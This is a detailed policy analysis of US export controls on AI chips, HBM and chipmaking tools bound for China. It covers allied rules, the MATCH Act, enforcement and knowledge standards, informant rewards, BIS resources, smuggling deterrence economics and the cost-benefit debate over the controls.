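BIS requires a license for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, delivers 819 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimeters, a density of 7.4. A stack of that size would have to run at about a quarter of that speed to stay within the limit, and every stack in production when BIS set the limit exceeded it. An exception allows qualifying companies, under certain conditions, to have stacks with a density below 3.3 packaged in China. The foreign direct product rule extends the HBM control to South Korean factories.

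The same rule controlled 24 more types of chipmaking tools, and BIS listed 140 more organizations alongside it. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over foreign tools that merely contain a chip made with American technology, as almost every modern tool does.

BIS exempted tools shipped from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which were expected to apply their own controls. The exemption did not cover South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. It spared Washington a dispute with its most important partners but left the largest foreign toolmakers under their own governments' rules.

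### How the allies' rules differ

| Country | Tools for China | Servicing and components | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Licenses for advanced tools going anywhere in China, and for most items going to advanced factories and listed companies | Americans need a license to support advanced factories; parts for Chinese makers of advanced tools need one too | License above the density limit |
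| Netherlands | Licenses for EUV, immersion DUV and some other tools, decided case by case | No general ban on servicing advanced factories | No large producer |
| Japan | Licenses for 23 types of tools added in 2023 | No general ban | US rule covers Micron's output |
| South Korea | Mainly the internationally agreed list | No general ban | US rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix |
| Taiwan | Permits for strategic goods, including those for listed companies such as Huawei and SMIC | No general ban | US rule covers Micron's output |

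The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT*, which endorses a bill to align these rules, says Dutch and Japanese companies "do not have matching restrictions". That is true of servicing and of sales to particular factories, but less true of lithography machines, because Dutch licensing covers all immersion models.

### How much equipment China buys

In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and similar companies. China had been the largest market for such tools for four straight years. Its share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among the toolmakers' top customers.

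Most of this equipment probably makes ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so the total overstates how much is used for AI. But many of these machines can also make chips for AI.

Later figures cover only some suppliers. The three big American toolmakers earned about $19 billion in revenue from China in 2025, according to an unsigned website, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*. ASML seems to have become less dependent on China. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts Chinese customers at about a fifth of its net revenue.

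### Five gaps

BIS's HBM limit doesn't apply to a package whose main function is processing, so permitted AI chips can carry HBM into China. Each Nvidia H20 has six stacks, and the roughly 1.5 million H20s in China contain about 9 million. If all 879,000 chips that BIS approved for sale by May 2026 were H200s, they would contain another 5.3 million. A buyer can't easily move these stacks to a Huawei processor, but they serve the same function in the Nvidia chips.

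SemiAnalysis has also reported a trade in cheap packages that combined HBM with a nominal processor so that the buyer could recover the memory. BIS could address both problems by adding a limit on total memory bandwidth to the entry for finished chips.

BIS published the HBM control on December 2, 2024, but gave companies until December 31 to comply. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. The 2.9 million dies that TSMC made were enough for 1.45 million. If the estimate is right, Huawei had enough memory for those dies but little to spare for chips made in China.

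Some controls apply only to factories known to make advanced chips, so a factory may already have its chipmaking tools by the time governments agree that it is advanced. The committee cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company Huali is preparing a 7-nanometer line in Shanghai. Huali's factory was not on the Entity List, and US allies had not restricted it.

Inspections don't solve this problem. US officials need permission from Chinese authorities to visit, which can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort them.

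Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC sell etching and deposition machines to Chinese factories. These toolmakers can buy some of the parts they can't make well themselves from foreign suppliers. A country that bans exports of finished machines but allows exports of their parts helps these companies compete with its own toolmakers.

**Servicing.** Chipmaking machines need constant repairs, parts and software updates. The US limits how Americans can support advanced Chinese factories, but those limits generally don't cover Dutch or Japanese engineers working for non-American companies. According to the committee, the *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML machines well enough to sustain 7-nanometer production. The factories used secondhand parts and outside engineers, so banning only ASML from servicing the machines would not have stopped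 them.

### Ways to close them

| Remedy | Gap it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade allies to match US rules | Foreign tools, parts and service | Slow, and governments can refuse |
| Extend US jurisdiction to foreign tools | The same, without the allies' consent | Damages relations with governments whose help enforcement needs |
| Ban tools for the whole country | Unlisted factories and resale within China | Blocks sales for harmless chips |
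| Control components | Chinese toolmakers' reliance on foreign parts | Many parts have other uses and many suppliers |
| Restrict servicing | Machines already in China | Independent engineers and secondhand parts |

Persuasion has worked at least once, in 2019, when the first Trump administration and the Dutch government kept EUV machines out of China. The committee says China still can't make 5-nanometer chips at scale. But that agreement covered one product from one company, which had only just begun to sell it widely. An agreement on DUV, etching and servicing would affect more companies, and they do much more business in China.

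The United States has the power to impose its rules on allies if persuasion fails. ASML's DUV machines use light sources built in San Diego, and BIS could prohibit their use in machines bound for China. An ally might comply but become less willing to share customs data or investigate its own companies.

A whole-country ban is easier to enforce than a ban on listed factories because an exporter only needs to know whether a machine is going to China. It suits tools that are essential for advanced chips and that China can't replace. For simpler tools, the lost trade is harder to justify.

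### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act combines all five remedies. As introduced in April 2026, it gave allies 150 days to match US restrictions, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It also named five Chinese chip companies in the statute and banned DUV exports to all of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

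The committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allows more time:

| Time after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| At once | US agencies start talks with the supplier countries |
| 90 days | They identify "chokepoint" tools and advanced Chinese factories, and repeat the review every year |
| 120 days | They report to Congress on the talks |
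| 240 days | Commerce tightens controls on American tools; the agencies certify that every ally has matched them or list those that haven't |
| Up to 300 days | The latest deadline for allies if Commerce uses its one waiver |
| 5 years | The Act expires |

If an ally hasn't matched the controls, Commerce would have to restrict that ally's chokepoint tools itself, either by claiming jurisdiction over the tools or by limiting what buyers may do with American components. The bill covers foreign items that contain any controlled American content or a chip presumably made using American technology. The December 2024 rule uses the same method but exempts allies. If an ally later adopted equivalent rules, the agencies could lift the US controls on its exports.

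Under the bill, a chokepoint tool is one that no country of concern makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The bill applies the same test to components, and directs the agencies to consider electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place, as well as light sources, optics and power generators. If Naura caught up with the best foreign etching machine, the foreign machine could lose its chokepoint status. Some tools stay on the list whether or not they meet the test, including immersion DUV machines and tools that allies or the United States already refuse by default to sell to China.

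Servicing at advanced factories, including remote troubleshooting, training and software updates, would need a license. Companies that make chipmaking equipment in China would count as restricted facilities, which would address the gap in controls on components.

The bill exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. The exemption avoids disrupting the world's supply of ordinary memory chips. But it leaves chipmaking tools in China that could pass to other owners, so BIS would need to track them.

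The long deadline also gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. At the 2024 rate of $38 billion a year, they could spend $25 billion on equipment and service in 240 days. The bill requires an account of steps against stockpiling before Commerce extends the deadline. It would be safer to require those steps from the first day, for example by capping each buyer's orders at its past average while the talks continue.

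### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Senators from both parties, including Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, sponsor the Senate companion bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

On December 8, IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027. By the next day, the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defense bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The deadlines in the final text may differ from those in the April version. If the final text kept a 240-day deadline and the president signed it on December 20, allies would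 have until August 17, 2027.

The Dutch government called the bill's control over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Its trade minister planned to lobby against the bill in Washington on December 9 and 10. The European Union's trade commissioner said allies should agree on such restrictions together. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The loss should be smaller if the exemption for foreign-owned factories survives.

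These objections also matter for enforcement. Dutch and Japanese officials can inspect their toolmakers' service records, while BIS would have to ask for them. Somewhat weaker rules that the two governments adopt willingly could work better than stricter American rules that they don't help enforce.

### What China makes now

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely:

| Evidence | 910C processors | H100-equivalents | HBM stacks needed |
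|---|---|---|---|
| US officials' upper estimate for 2025 | 200,000 | 158,000 | 1.6 million |
| Huawei's plan for 2026, as Bloomberg reported it in September 2025 | 600,000 | 473,000 | 4.8 million |

The first row treats all the "advanced AI chips" in the officials' estimate as 910Cs. Bloomberg's figure was a plan, so it doesn't show what Huawei has made. Neither row separates processors that use TSMC's dies from those made entirely in China.

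The House Select Committee says SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips "at production volume". That seems to conflict with the committee's own account of Chinese factories sustaining 7-nanometer production for phones and AI chips. SMIC more likely makes such chips in quantity, but with many defects and at a higher cost than TSMC.

The evidence of a bottleneck is stronger for memory. According to the committee, China's main memory maker, CXMT, had not reached mass production of HBM, which left China with virtually no domestic supply. SemiAnalysis had projected in 2025 that CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs. Huawei has also announced its own HBM for its Ascend 950 processors. The first version was to provide 1,600 gigabytes per second per processor, 40% of the H20's bandwidth, but the announced speed is not evidence of how many Huawei can make.

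If memory is the tighter limit, stopping HBM imports is the quickest way to reduce China's output of AI processors. New limits on lithography would take longer to work because Chinese factories already have many DUV machines. Tools for stacking memory are especially important to control, since CXMT needs them to replace the imports.

### Do tighter rules speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Critics of equipment controls argue that the controls give Chinese toolmakers customers they couldn't win otherwise. A factory normally prefers a proven foreign machine. If it can't buy one, it has to try a Chinese one, whose maker then earns revenue and learns from the machine's faults. Foreign toolmakers lose income that pays for research.

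BIS's own account gives this some support. The agency found in 2024 that China was responding to the restrictions by building alternative factories and funding domestic toolmakers. Chinese tools have since moved onto more advanced production lines, according to the House Select Committee.

China was trying to replace foreign tools long before the controls began. BIS notes that China's leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Continued foreign sales would not end that policy.

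The EUV restriction is the best available test of how long a control can last. Reuters also reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. The 2019 restriction may have encouraged that project, but it will still have kept China from producing chips with EUV for about a decade.

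EUV is an unusually favorable case for export controls because only ASML could supply it. The critics' argument is stronger for cleaning and etching machines, where Chinese suppliers are closer to the leaders. Banning those machines would sacrifice sales for a short delay, and it would be most counterproductive if foreign companies kept selling Naura and AMEC the parts to build replacements. Governments that ban a tool should therefore control its hardest-to-make components too.

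## Proving violations and enforcing the rules

A ban on chips or chipmaking machines deters a seller only if the government can find a violation, prove it and collect the penalty. Proof often depends on what the seller knew, because the company that sells a server is rarely the one that sends it to China.

### What the government has to prove

In a criminal case, prosecutors must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the law willfully. BIS brings civil cases itself and only has to show that a violation was more likely than not. It can impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew of the violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so (Grunewald and Fist, 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*).

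Some license requirements apply only if the seller has knowledge, so BIS must prove that knowledge even in a civil case. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 control on data centers depends on the exporter's knowledge at the time of the transaction.

The definition of knowledge has included awareness of a "high probability" since 1996, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog. BIS has recently begun to rely more heavily on that part of the definition. In July 2025, the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to a $140 million settlement with BIS and the Justice Department over exports to China. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) points out that BIS based its part of the case on what the company had "reason to know", not just on what it actually knew.

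In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lower standard for knowledge, but never adopted it. The proposal would have asked what a reasonable person would have known and replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". A seller who should have seen a 55% chance of diversion would have had knowledge under that wording, but could argue under the present one that 55% isn't high.

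### How a red flag becomes knowledge

If nothing about a sale looks suspicious, BIS's guidance generally lets the seller rely on what the customer says. A red flag, such as a customer who refuses installation, obliges the seller to ask questions. If the answers don't explain it, the seller must cancel the sale or take the matter to BIS. If the seller ships anyway, BIS has evidence of "conscious disregard" of the facts and can infer knowledge from it.

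Suppose Osprey, an invented distributor in California, sells 50 eight-chip B200 servers for $20 million to Linden, a company in Japan. Linden says it will install them in Osaka but sends them to Shenzhen. Selling to an ordinary Japanese buyer requires no license, so Osprey's liability depends on what it knew.

| What happened | Osprey's likely position |
|---|---|
| Linden has run data centers for ten years and shows a real lease and power contract | Not liable |
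| Linden is three months old and a Hong Kong trading company pays; Osprey asks nothing | Liable; BIS can infer knowledge |
| Osprey asks, and accepts a one-sentence letter that doesn't explain the payment | Probably liable |
| Osprey checks the payer, visits the site and calls the landlord, but a careful fraud deceives it | Probably not liable |
| Osprey learns of the diversion a month later and sends spare parts for the servers | Liable for sending the parts |
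| Linden is in Malaysia, and Osprey has never heard of the November 2026 rule | Liable in a civil case; a criminal conviction is unlikely |

The outcome is less clear if only Osprey's sales manager knows the truth. Export Law Blog observes that neither the definition of knowledge nor the section on violations specifies when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. The Supermicro case raises this problem, since prosecutors say the defendants deceived the company's compliance staff. BIS could settle the question by treating the knowledge of anyone who negotiates or approves a sale as the company's.

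The knowledge standard also gives companies a reason not to investigate too closely. If Osprey asks ten questions and gets one bad answer, it has to give up the sale or risk a penalty, while a competitor that noticed nothing can ship. Grunewald and Fist argue that the law encourages companies to do the minimum needed to avoid legal exposure.

### Making violations easier to prove

| Design | What the government would have to prove | How it fails |
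|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for diversion | The chips reached a prohibited place or user | Sellers drop small, honest customers |
| Mandatory checks on intermediaries | The reseller skipped a check | Resellers file forged papers |
| Presumption of diversion | The owner can't account for the chips | It penalizes owners who keep poor records |
| Audits by outside firms | The audit found chips missing, or the auditor lied | The company picks a lenient auditor, or stages the site |
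| Rewards for informants | The same as now, with a witness to help | BIS has no fine to share if the violator can't pay |

Strict liability would make Osprey responsible for Linden's diversion however carefully Osprey had checked. Strict liability suits large manufacturers, which can spread the cost over many sales and demand guarantees from distributors. A small reseller might stop selling to new companies, or form a separate company for each large order and let it go bankrupt.

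Mandatory checks suit resellers better. C4ADS found that regional Chinese resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products often handle university purchases, so it recommends stronger and consistently enforced verification requirements for intermediaries. BIS would have to specify the checks, such as confirming the site's power supply with the utility, because a general duty of care would lead back to arguments about what was reasonable. Grunewald and Fist propose that companies also notify BIS of each export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip. An investigator could then trace a missing server to its last declared owner.

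BIS already presumes that advanced chips from foundries are AI chips, and it could use a similar presumption for diversion. If an owner couldn't produce a chip or explain its absence within, say, 30 days, BIS would treat the chip as diverted when deciding on penalties and future licenses. Prosecutors would still have to prove a crime in the usual way.

Outside auditors could carry out many more inspections than BIS can. But an auditor whose fee depends on the company has a reason to overlook problems. BIS could assign auditors from an approved list, have the company pay a fixed fee, and penalize auditors who certify chips they haven't tested.

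### The bill to reward informants

A warehouse worker who repacks diverted servers knows more about the diversion than an officer in Washington does. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would give informants 10% to 30% of any fine that BIS collects because of their information. If Osprey paid the maximum fine of $40 million, the informant would get $4 million to $12 million.

Foreigners could qualify for payment, which matters because most diversion happens abroad. Informants could report anonymously through a lawyer, though BIS could require their names before paying them. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting could sue to get their jobs back and recover twice their lost pay.

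The bill restricts awards for compliance staff and internal auditors, partly so that they don't bypass their own company's procedures. They could qualify 120 days after reporting internally, or sooner if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that significant financial harm was likely. But the Supermicro defendants allegedly sent $510 million of servers to China in about three weeks, so a wait of a few days would be more sensible for chips about to leave the country.

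The bill also calculates awards only from fines, even though it describes a program that covers seized property too. If BIS seized $20 million of servers from a shell company with no money, the informant might get nothing. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House version as introduced would also have paid awards only if the collected fine exceeded $1 million. Even the maximum fine on the sale of one $400,000 server would fall below that threshold.

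The Senate unanimously passed its version of the Stop Stealing our Chips Act on May 20, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* last recorded the Senate bill as "held at the desk" in the House. The act is not among the three chip bills that AIAIAI.FYI lists in the December defense bill. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027.

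Grunewald and Fist credit a similar reward program at the Securities and Exchange Commission with helping to collect $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties since 2011. They also recommend *qui tam* suits, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. These suits could go ahead even when BIS has no agent free to take the case.

### BIS's staff and workload

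BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for more than twice as much money (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The agency-wide figures come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
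| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average agent's workload at 26 cases and 19 leads. The 2027 request includes 290 more agents, which would roughly halve that workload if the number of cases stayed the same. Rewards and notifications would increase the workload again by producing more leads.

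The request does much less for licensing. Kessler gave no number for license officers, and the 38 positions the request seeks for the unit that handles licensing would go to engineers and technical experts who support enforcement cases. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* makes the same criticism.

BIS's estimates imply 720 extra applications a year: 375 from the foundry rule, 100 from the H200 policy and 245 if the Affiliates Rule returns. If the November 2026 rule adds 300, and each of these 1,020 applications takes one officer a week, BIS needs about 23 officers to work only on them. If it also visits the 300 sites twice in the first year, and each officer can make 50 visits, it needs 12 officers abroad, almost half of the present 25, who also check other kinds of controlled exports.

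Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Past results support this. BIS's enforcement unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. But the Cadence settlement alone equals about half of that sum. An agency that has to earn its budget would raise more by pursuing large American companies than by pursuing smugglers who hide their money, even if the smugglers move more chips.

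Funding is only part of the problem. GAO, Congress's auditing office, found that BIS's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but the agency had no long-term plan for the staff it needs.

### When the penalty outweighs the profit

The civil penalty for each violation can reach twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, whichever is higher. Inflation adjustments have raised the fixed amount to about $374,000, so it applies only to transactions below about $187,000, such as sales of a few chips but not of whole AI servers. Willful violations can also lead to criminal fines and prison.

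Suppose a smuggler buys an eight-chip server for $400,000 and sells it in China. The maximum civil fine, based on the purchase price, is $800,000. If the smuggler keeps the proceeds even when caught, the fine outweighs the profit when:

Probability of paying > profit ÷ fine

At a resale price of $600,000, the profit is $200,000 and the break-even probability is 25%. The calculation changes if US or foreign officers also seize the server before the smuggler is paid. The smuggler then earns nothing from that server and loses its $400,000 cost as well as the fine:

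Break-even probability = profit ÷ (profit + fine + cost of server)

| Resale price | Profit | Break-even with the fine alone | Break-even with seizure too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $440,000 | $40,000 | 5% | 3% |
| $600,000 | $200,000 | 25% | 14% |
| $800,000 | $400,000 | 50% | 25% |

These figures leave out freight, bribes and prison, but they suggest that fines can deter a distributor with a 10% margin much more easily than a smuggler who doubles the price.

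Epoch AI's central guess was that a quarter of diverted computing power is discovered. If every discovery led to the maximum fine, the expected fine would be just enough to offset a 50% markup. If BIS proves half of the cases it discovers and collects the fine in half of those, the probability of paying falls to about 6%, and the expected fine alone outweighs only markups below 12.5%.

BIS's enforcement chief, quoted by Free Press Journal, said the statute's financial penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". Tripling the maximum fine would lower the break-even probability for a doubled price from 50% to 17%. A fine of $2.4 million instead of $800,000 would change the behavior of companies with assets, but not of shell companies that can't pay either amount. For smugglers, seizures, arrests and cutting off their supply matter more than fines. Prison is a serious threat to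 brokers who travel to the United States, but a much weaker one to those who stay in China.

### Signs that a control is failing

The amount BIS collects in fines is a poor measure of success because it can rise either when detection improves or when smuggling grows. Several other measures are more informative, though each can mislead.

| Sign of failure | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
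| Smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones elsewhere | Chinese buyers have enough lawful or domestic chips |
| Dealers offer large stocks and deliver within weeks | Several dealers advertise the same stock |
| A country imports many more servers than its data centers can power | Servers are waiting for buildings to open |
| A country's imports continue but license applications don't arrive | The buyers qualify for an exemption |
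| Owners can't produce randomly chosen chips | They replaced faulty chips and kept poor records |

Prices are useful because the gap between a chip's price in China and its price elsewhere has to cover the cost and risk of smuggling. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States, and that dealers delivered them in weeks. They also counted 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Taken at face value, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though they call the data patchy and probably unreliable. This evidence suggests that the controls added little to the cost of buying a banned chip that year.

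By late 2026 the top price for a B300 server in Shenzhen was $3.4 million. That suggests smuggling has become harder or riskier, but demand for the newest chips has also grown. BIS could separate the two effects by collecting monthly quotes for the same server in Shenzhen and Singapore. An equal rise in both cities would probably be due to demand, and a rise only in Shenzhen to the controls.

Delays within the government can also weaken enforcement. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and BIS listed the company in November 2026. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it. BIS could publish the median time between receiving a credible lead and deciding to act or close the case, without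 naming any company. If that time is longer than a smuggler needs to set up a new company and place the next order, penalties will fall on companies that have already stopped trading.

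## Weighing a new control against its costs

A control that BIS can enforce may still do more harm than good. To judge a proposal, a designer has to estimate how much computing power Chinese developers would lose and how much the control would harm American companies, their customers and allied governments.

### What to count

As with the license requirement for the five countries, the benefit is the computing power that the control keeps from Chinese companies, minus what buyers manage to replace.

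If a control blocks 80% of the 200,000 H100-equivalents that a route supplies to China, and buyers replace half of what they lose, China ends up with 80,000 fewer. Replacements can come from any other route, including Chinese factories.

A control's effect also depends on who loses the chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to match the leading American ones. Taking 80,000 H100-equivalents from one large cluster would therefore hinder frontier training more than taking the same amount from hundreds of small companies.

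Lost sales are the easiest cost to put in dollars. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warned that Nvidia was about to export more than 1.3 million H20s worth over $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. The table compares blocking those sales with blocking sales of H200s, using the earlier estimate of $33,500 per H200.

| Chip refused | Revenue lost per chip | Per H100 of arithmetic denied | Per H100 of memory bandwidth denied |
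|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12,300 | $82,000 | $10,300 |
| H200 | $33,500 | $33,500 | $23,400 |

Blocking H200 sales costs less than half as much as blocking H20 sales for the same slowdown in training, but blocking H20 sales is cheaper if the aim is to limit how many users Chinese models can serve. Forgone revenue also overstates the loss when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the blocked chips, or others made with the same factory capacity, to someone else.

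Compliance costs depend mostly on how many honest companies a control covers. Location checks look cheap by this measure. Epoch AI's estimate implies that smugglers moved roughly 330,000 H100-equivalents a year in 2024 and 2025. If location checks stopped a tenth of this smuggling, landmark servers would cost about $380 per H100-equivalent stopped, using the high estimate of $12.5 million a year and not counting operators' time.

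The costs of diplomatic friction and retaliation are harder to estimate. If China retaliates by stopping magnet sales, manufacturers outside the chip industry will lose money.

### The case for closing every route

Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsors the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls, according to Tan, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has given similar warnings. They reason that a chip is dangerous because of the calculations it performs, which a renter can use just as an owner can. By that reasoning, controls that bar Tencent from having 15,000 B200s in Shenzhen should also bar it from using the same number in Japan.

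The inconsistency is real, at least for training, but the government could also remove it by letting Tencent buy the chips. The case for closing the gap therefore depends on a second claim, that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese AI back.

There is good evidence that China is short of advanced chips. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith put American production for the year at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% of the American total. Feith also noted that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. They may be lobbying for more chips, but buyers in Shenzhen are also paying up to $3.4 million of their own money for a B300 server. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* adds that the Chinese foundry SMIC's 5-nanometer-class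 process costs an estimated 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and yields about a third as many good chips.

The gain from a single large sale can be considerable. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 280,000 H200s would bring DeepSeek's computing power level with that of xAI's Colossus 2 data center in March 2026. That is less than a third of the 879,000 chips BIS had approved for China by May.

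Moonshot's Kimi K3 complicates this side's case because it came close to the best American models despite the shortage. If Moonshot rented banned chips, as a White House official alleges, that is a reason to block such rentals. The model's performance also suggests that controls do more to limit how widely Chinese companies can deploy their models than to keep any one model from approaching the frontier.

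### The case against, and how well it holds up

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known opponent of export controls. In an April 2026 interview quoted in Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity*, he said policy had driven the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world, and that conceding another market would be "a disservice to our country". Nvidia also argues that foreign developers who use American chips become tied to American technology, which would give Washington influence over them.

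Washington has already tried allowing some advanced chip sales to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the January decision on H200s as a willingness to trade "strict exclusion for managed access". But only 5% to 8% of the approved chips arrived, partly because Beijing restricted imports. Such sales can't make Chinese companies dependent on American chips if Beijing won't let them buy the chips. The trial was short, though, and Nvidia itself stopped shipping in November.

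The second objection is that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls have gained time but also pushed Chinese companies into building a separate industry. Chinese production is certainly growing, but the strength of the objection depends on whether that production can replace the supply the controls cut off.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei's production would grow very fast, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. This is strong evidence that Huawei won't catch Nvidia soon, but weaker evidence that controls don't help Huawei, because its chip production still grows fivefold and its output falls relative to Nvidia's only because Nvidia grows much faster. China could still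 end up with enough chips for its military or for one leading laboratory.

Opponents also warn that third countries will turn to Chinese suppliers. Tan notes that identity checks raise costs for foreign data centers and could lead them to prefer chips with fewer conditions. For now, few Chinese chips are available to them. The commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise, and Dohmen, 2026) points out that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies.

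Influence through chips also has limits, because a country can buy all its chips from Nvidia and still run Chinese AI. The same commentary counts at least 16 companies outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, many of them on American chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticizes the assumption that governments will readily give up sovereignty for access to American technology, and Harithas (2025) suggested that countries facing chip quotas might band together in a "Third Way". Controls with many conditions give governments a reason to try this, even if building an alternative takes years.

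The last objection concerns leverage. Tan describes cloud controls as a lever that Washington can pull only once. If it cuts off rentals now, it can't threaten to do so in a crisis, and Chinese companies will have used the time in between to find alternatives. The Affiliates Rule suggests that such controls can be reused to some extent, because the United States imposed the rule, suspended it in a trade deal and can bring it back. But Tan also observes that American leverage is waning as Beijing steers companies to domestic chips. The threat of a cutoff therefore probably loses value every year, which weakens the case for saving it.

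### Rare earths and the truce

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. It controls 93% of the world's manufacturing of these magnets, and the US defense industry depends on them.

According to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, China put certain rare earths under export control in April 2025. In October it greatly widened those controls and added some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Tan describes the October move as retaliation for the Affiliates Rule, prompted in part by American tariffs. Because the rule and the tariffs came at the same time, nobody can say how much retaliation the rule would have provoked by itself.

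After a summit in South Korea, the two governments each suspended their newest restrictions for a year, starting in November 2025. In September 2026 they extended the truce by only two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that American officials thought rare-earth deliveries were falling short even during the truce.

BIS announced the remote access rule on November 16. The next day, China's Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying American law in other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

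What followed was milder. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. Five days later China extended its suspension of a near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this "continued goodwill and flexibility". A separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users stayed in force.

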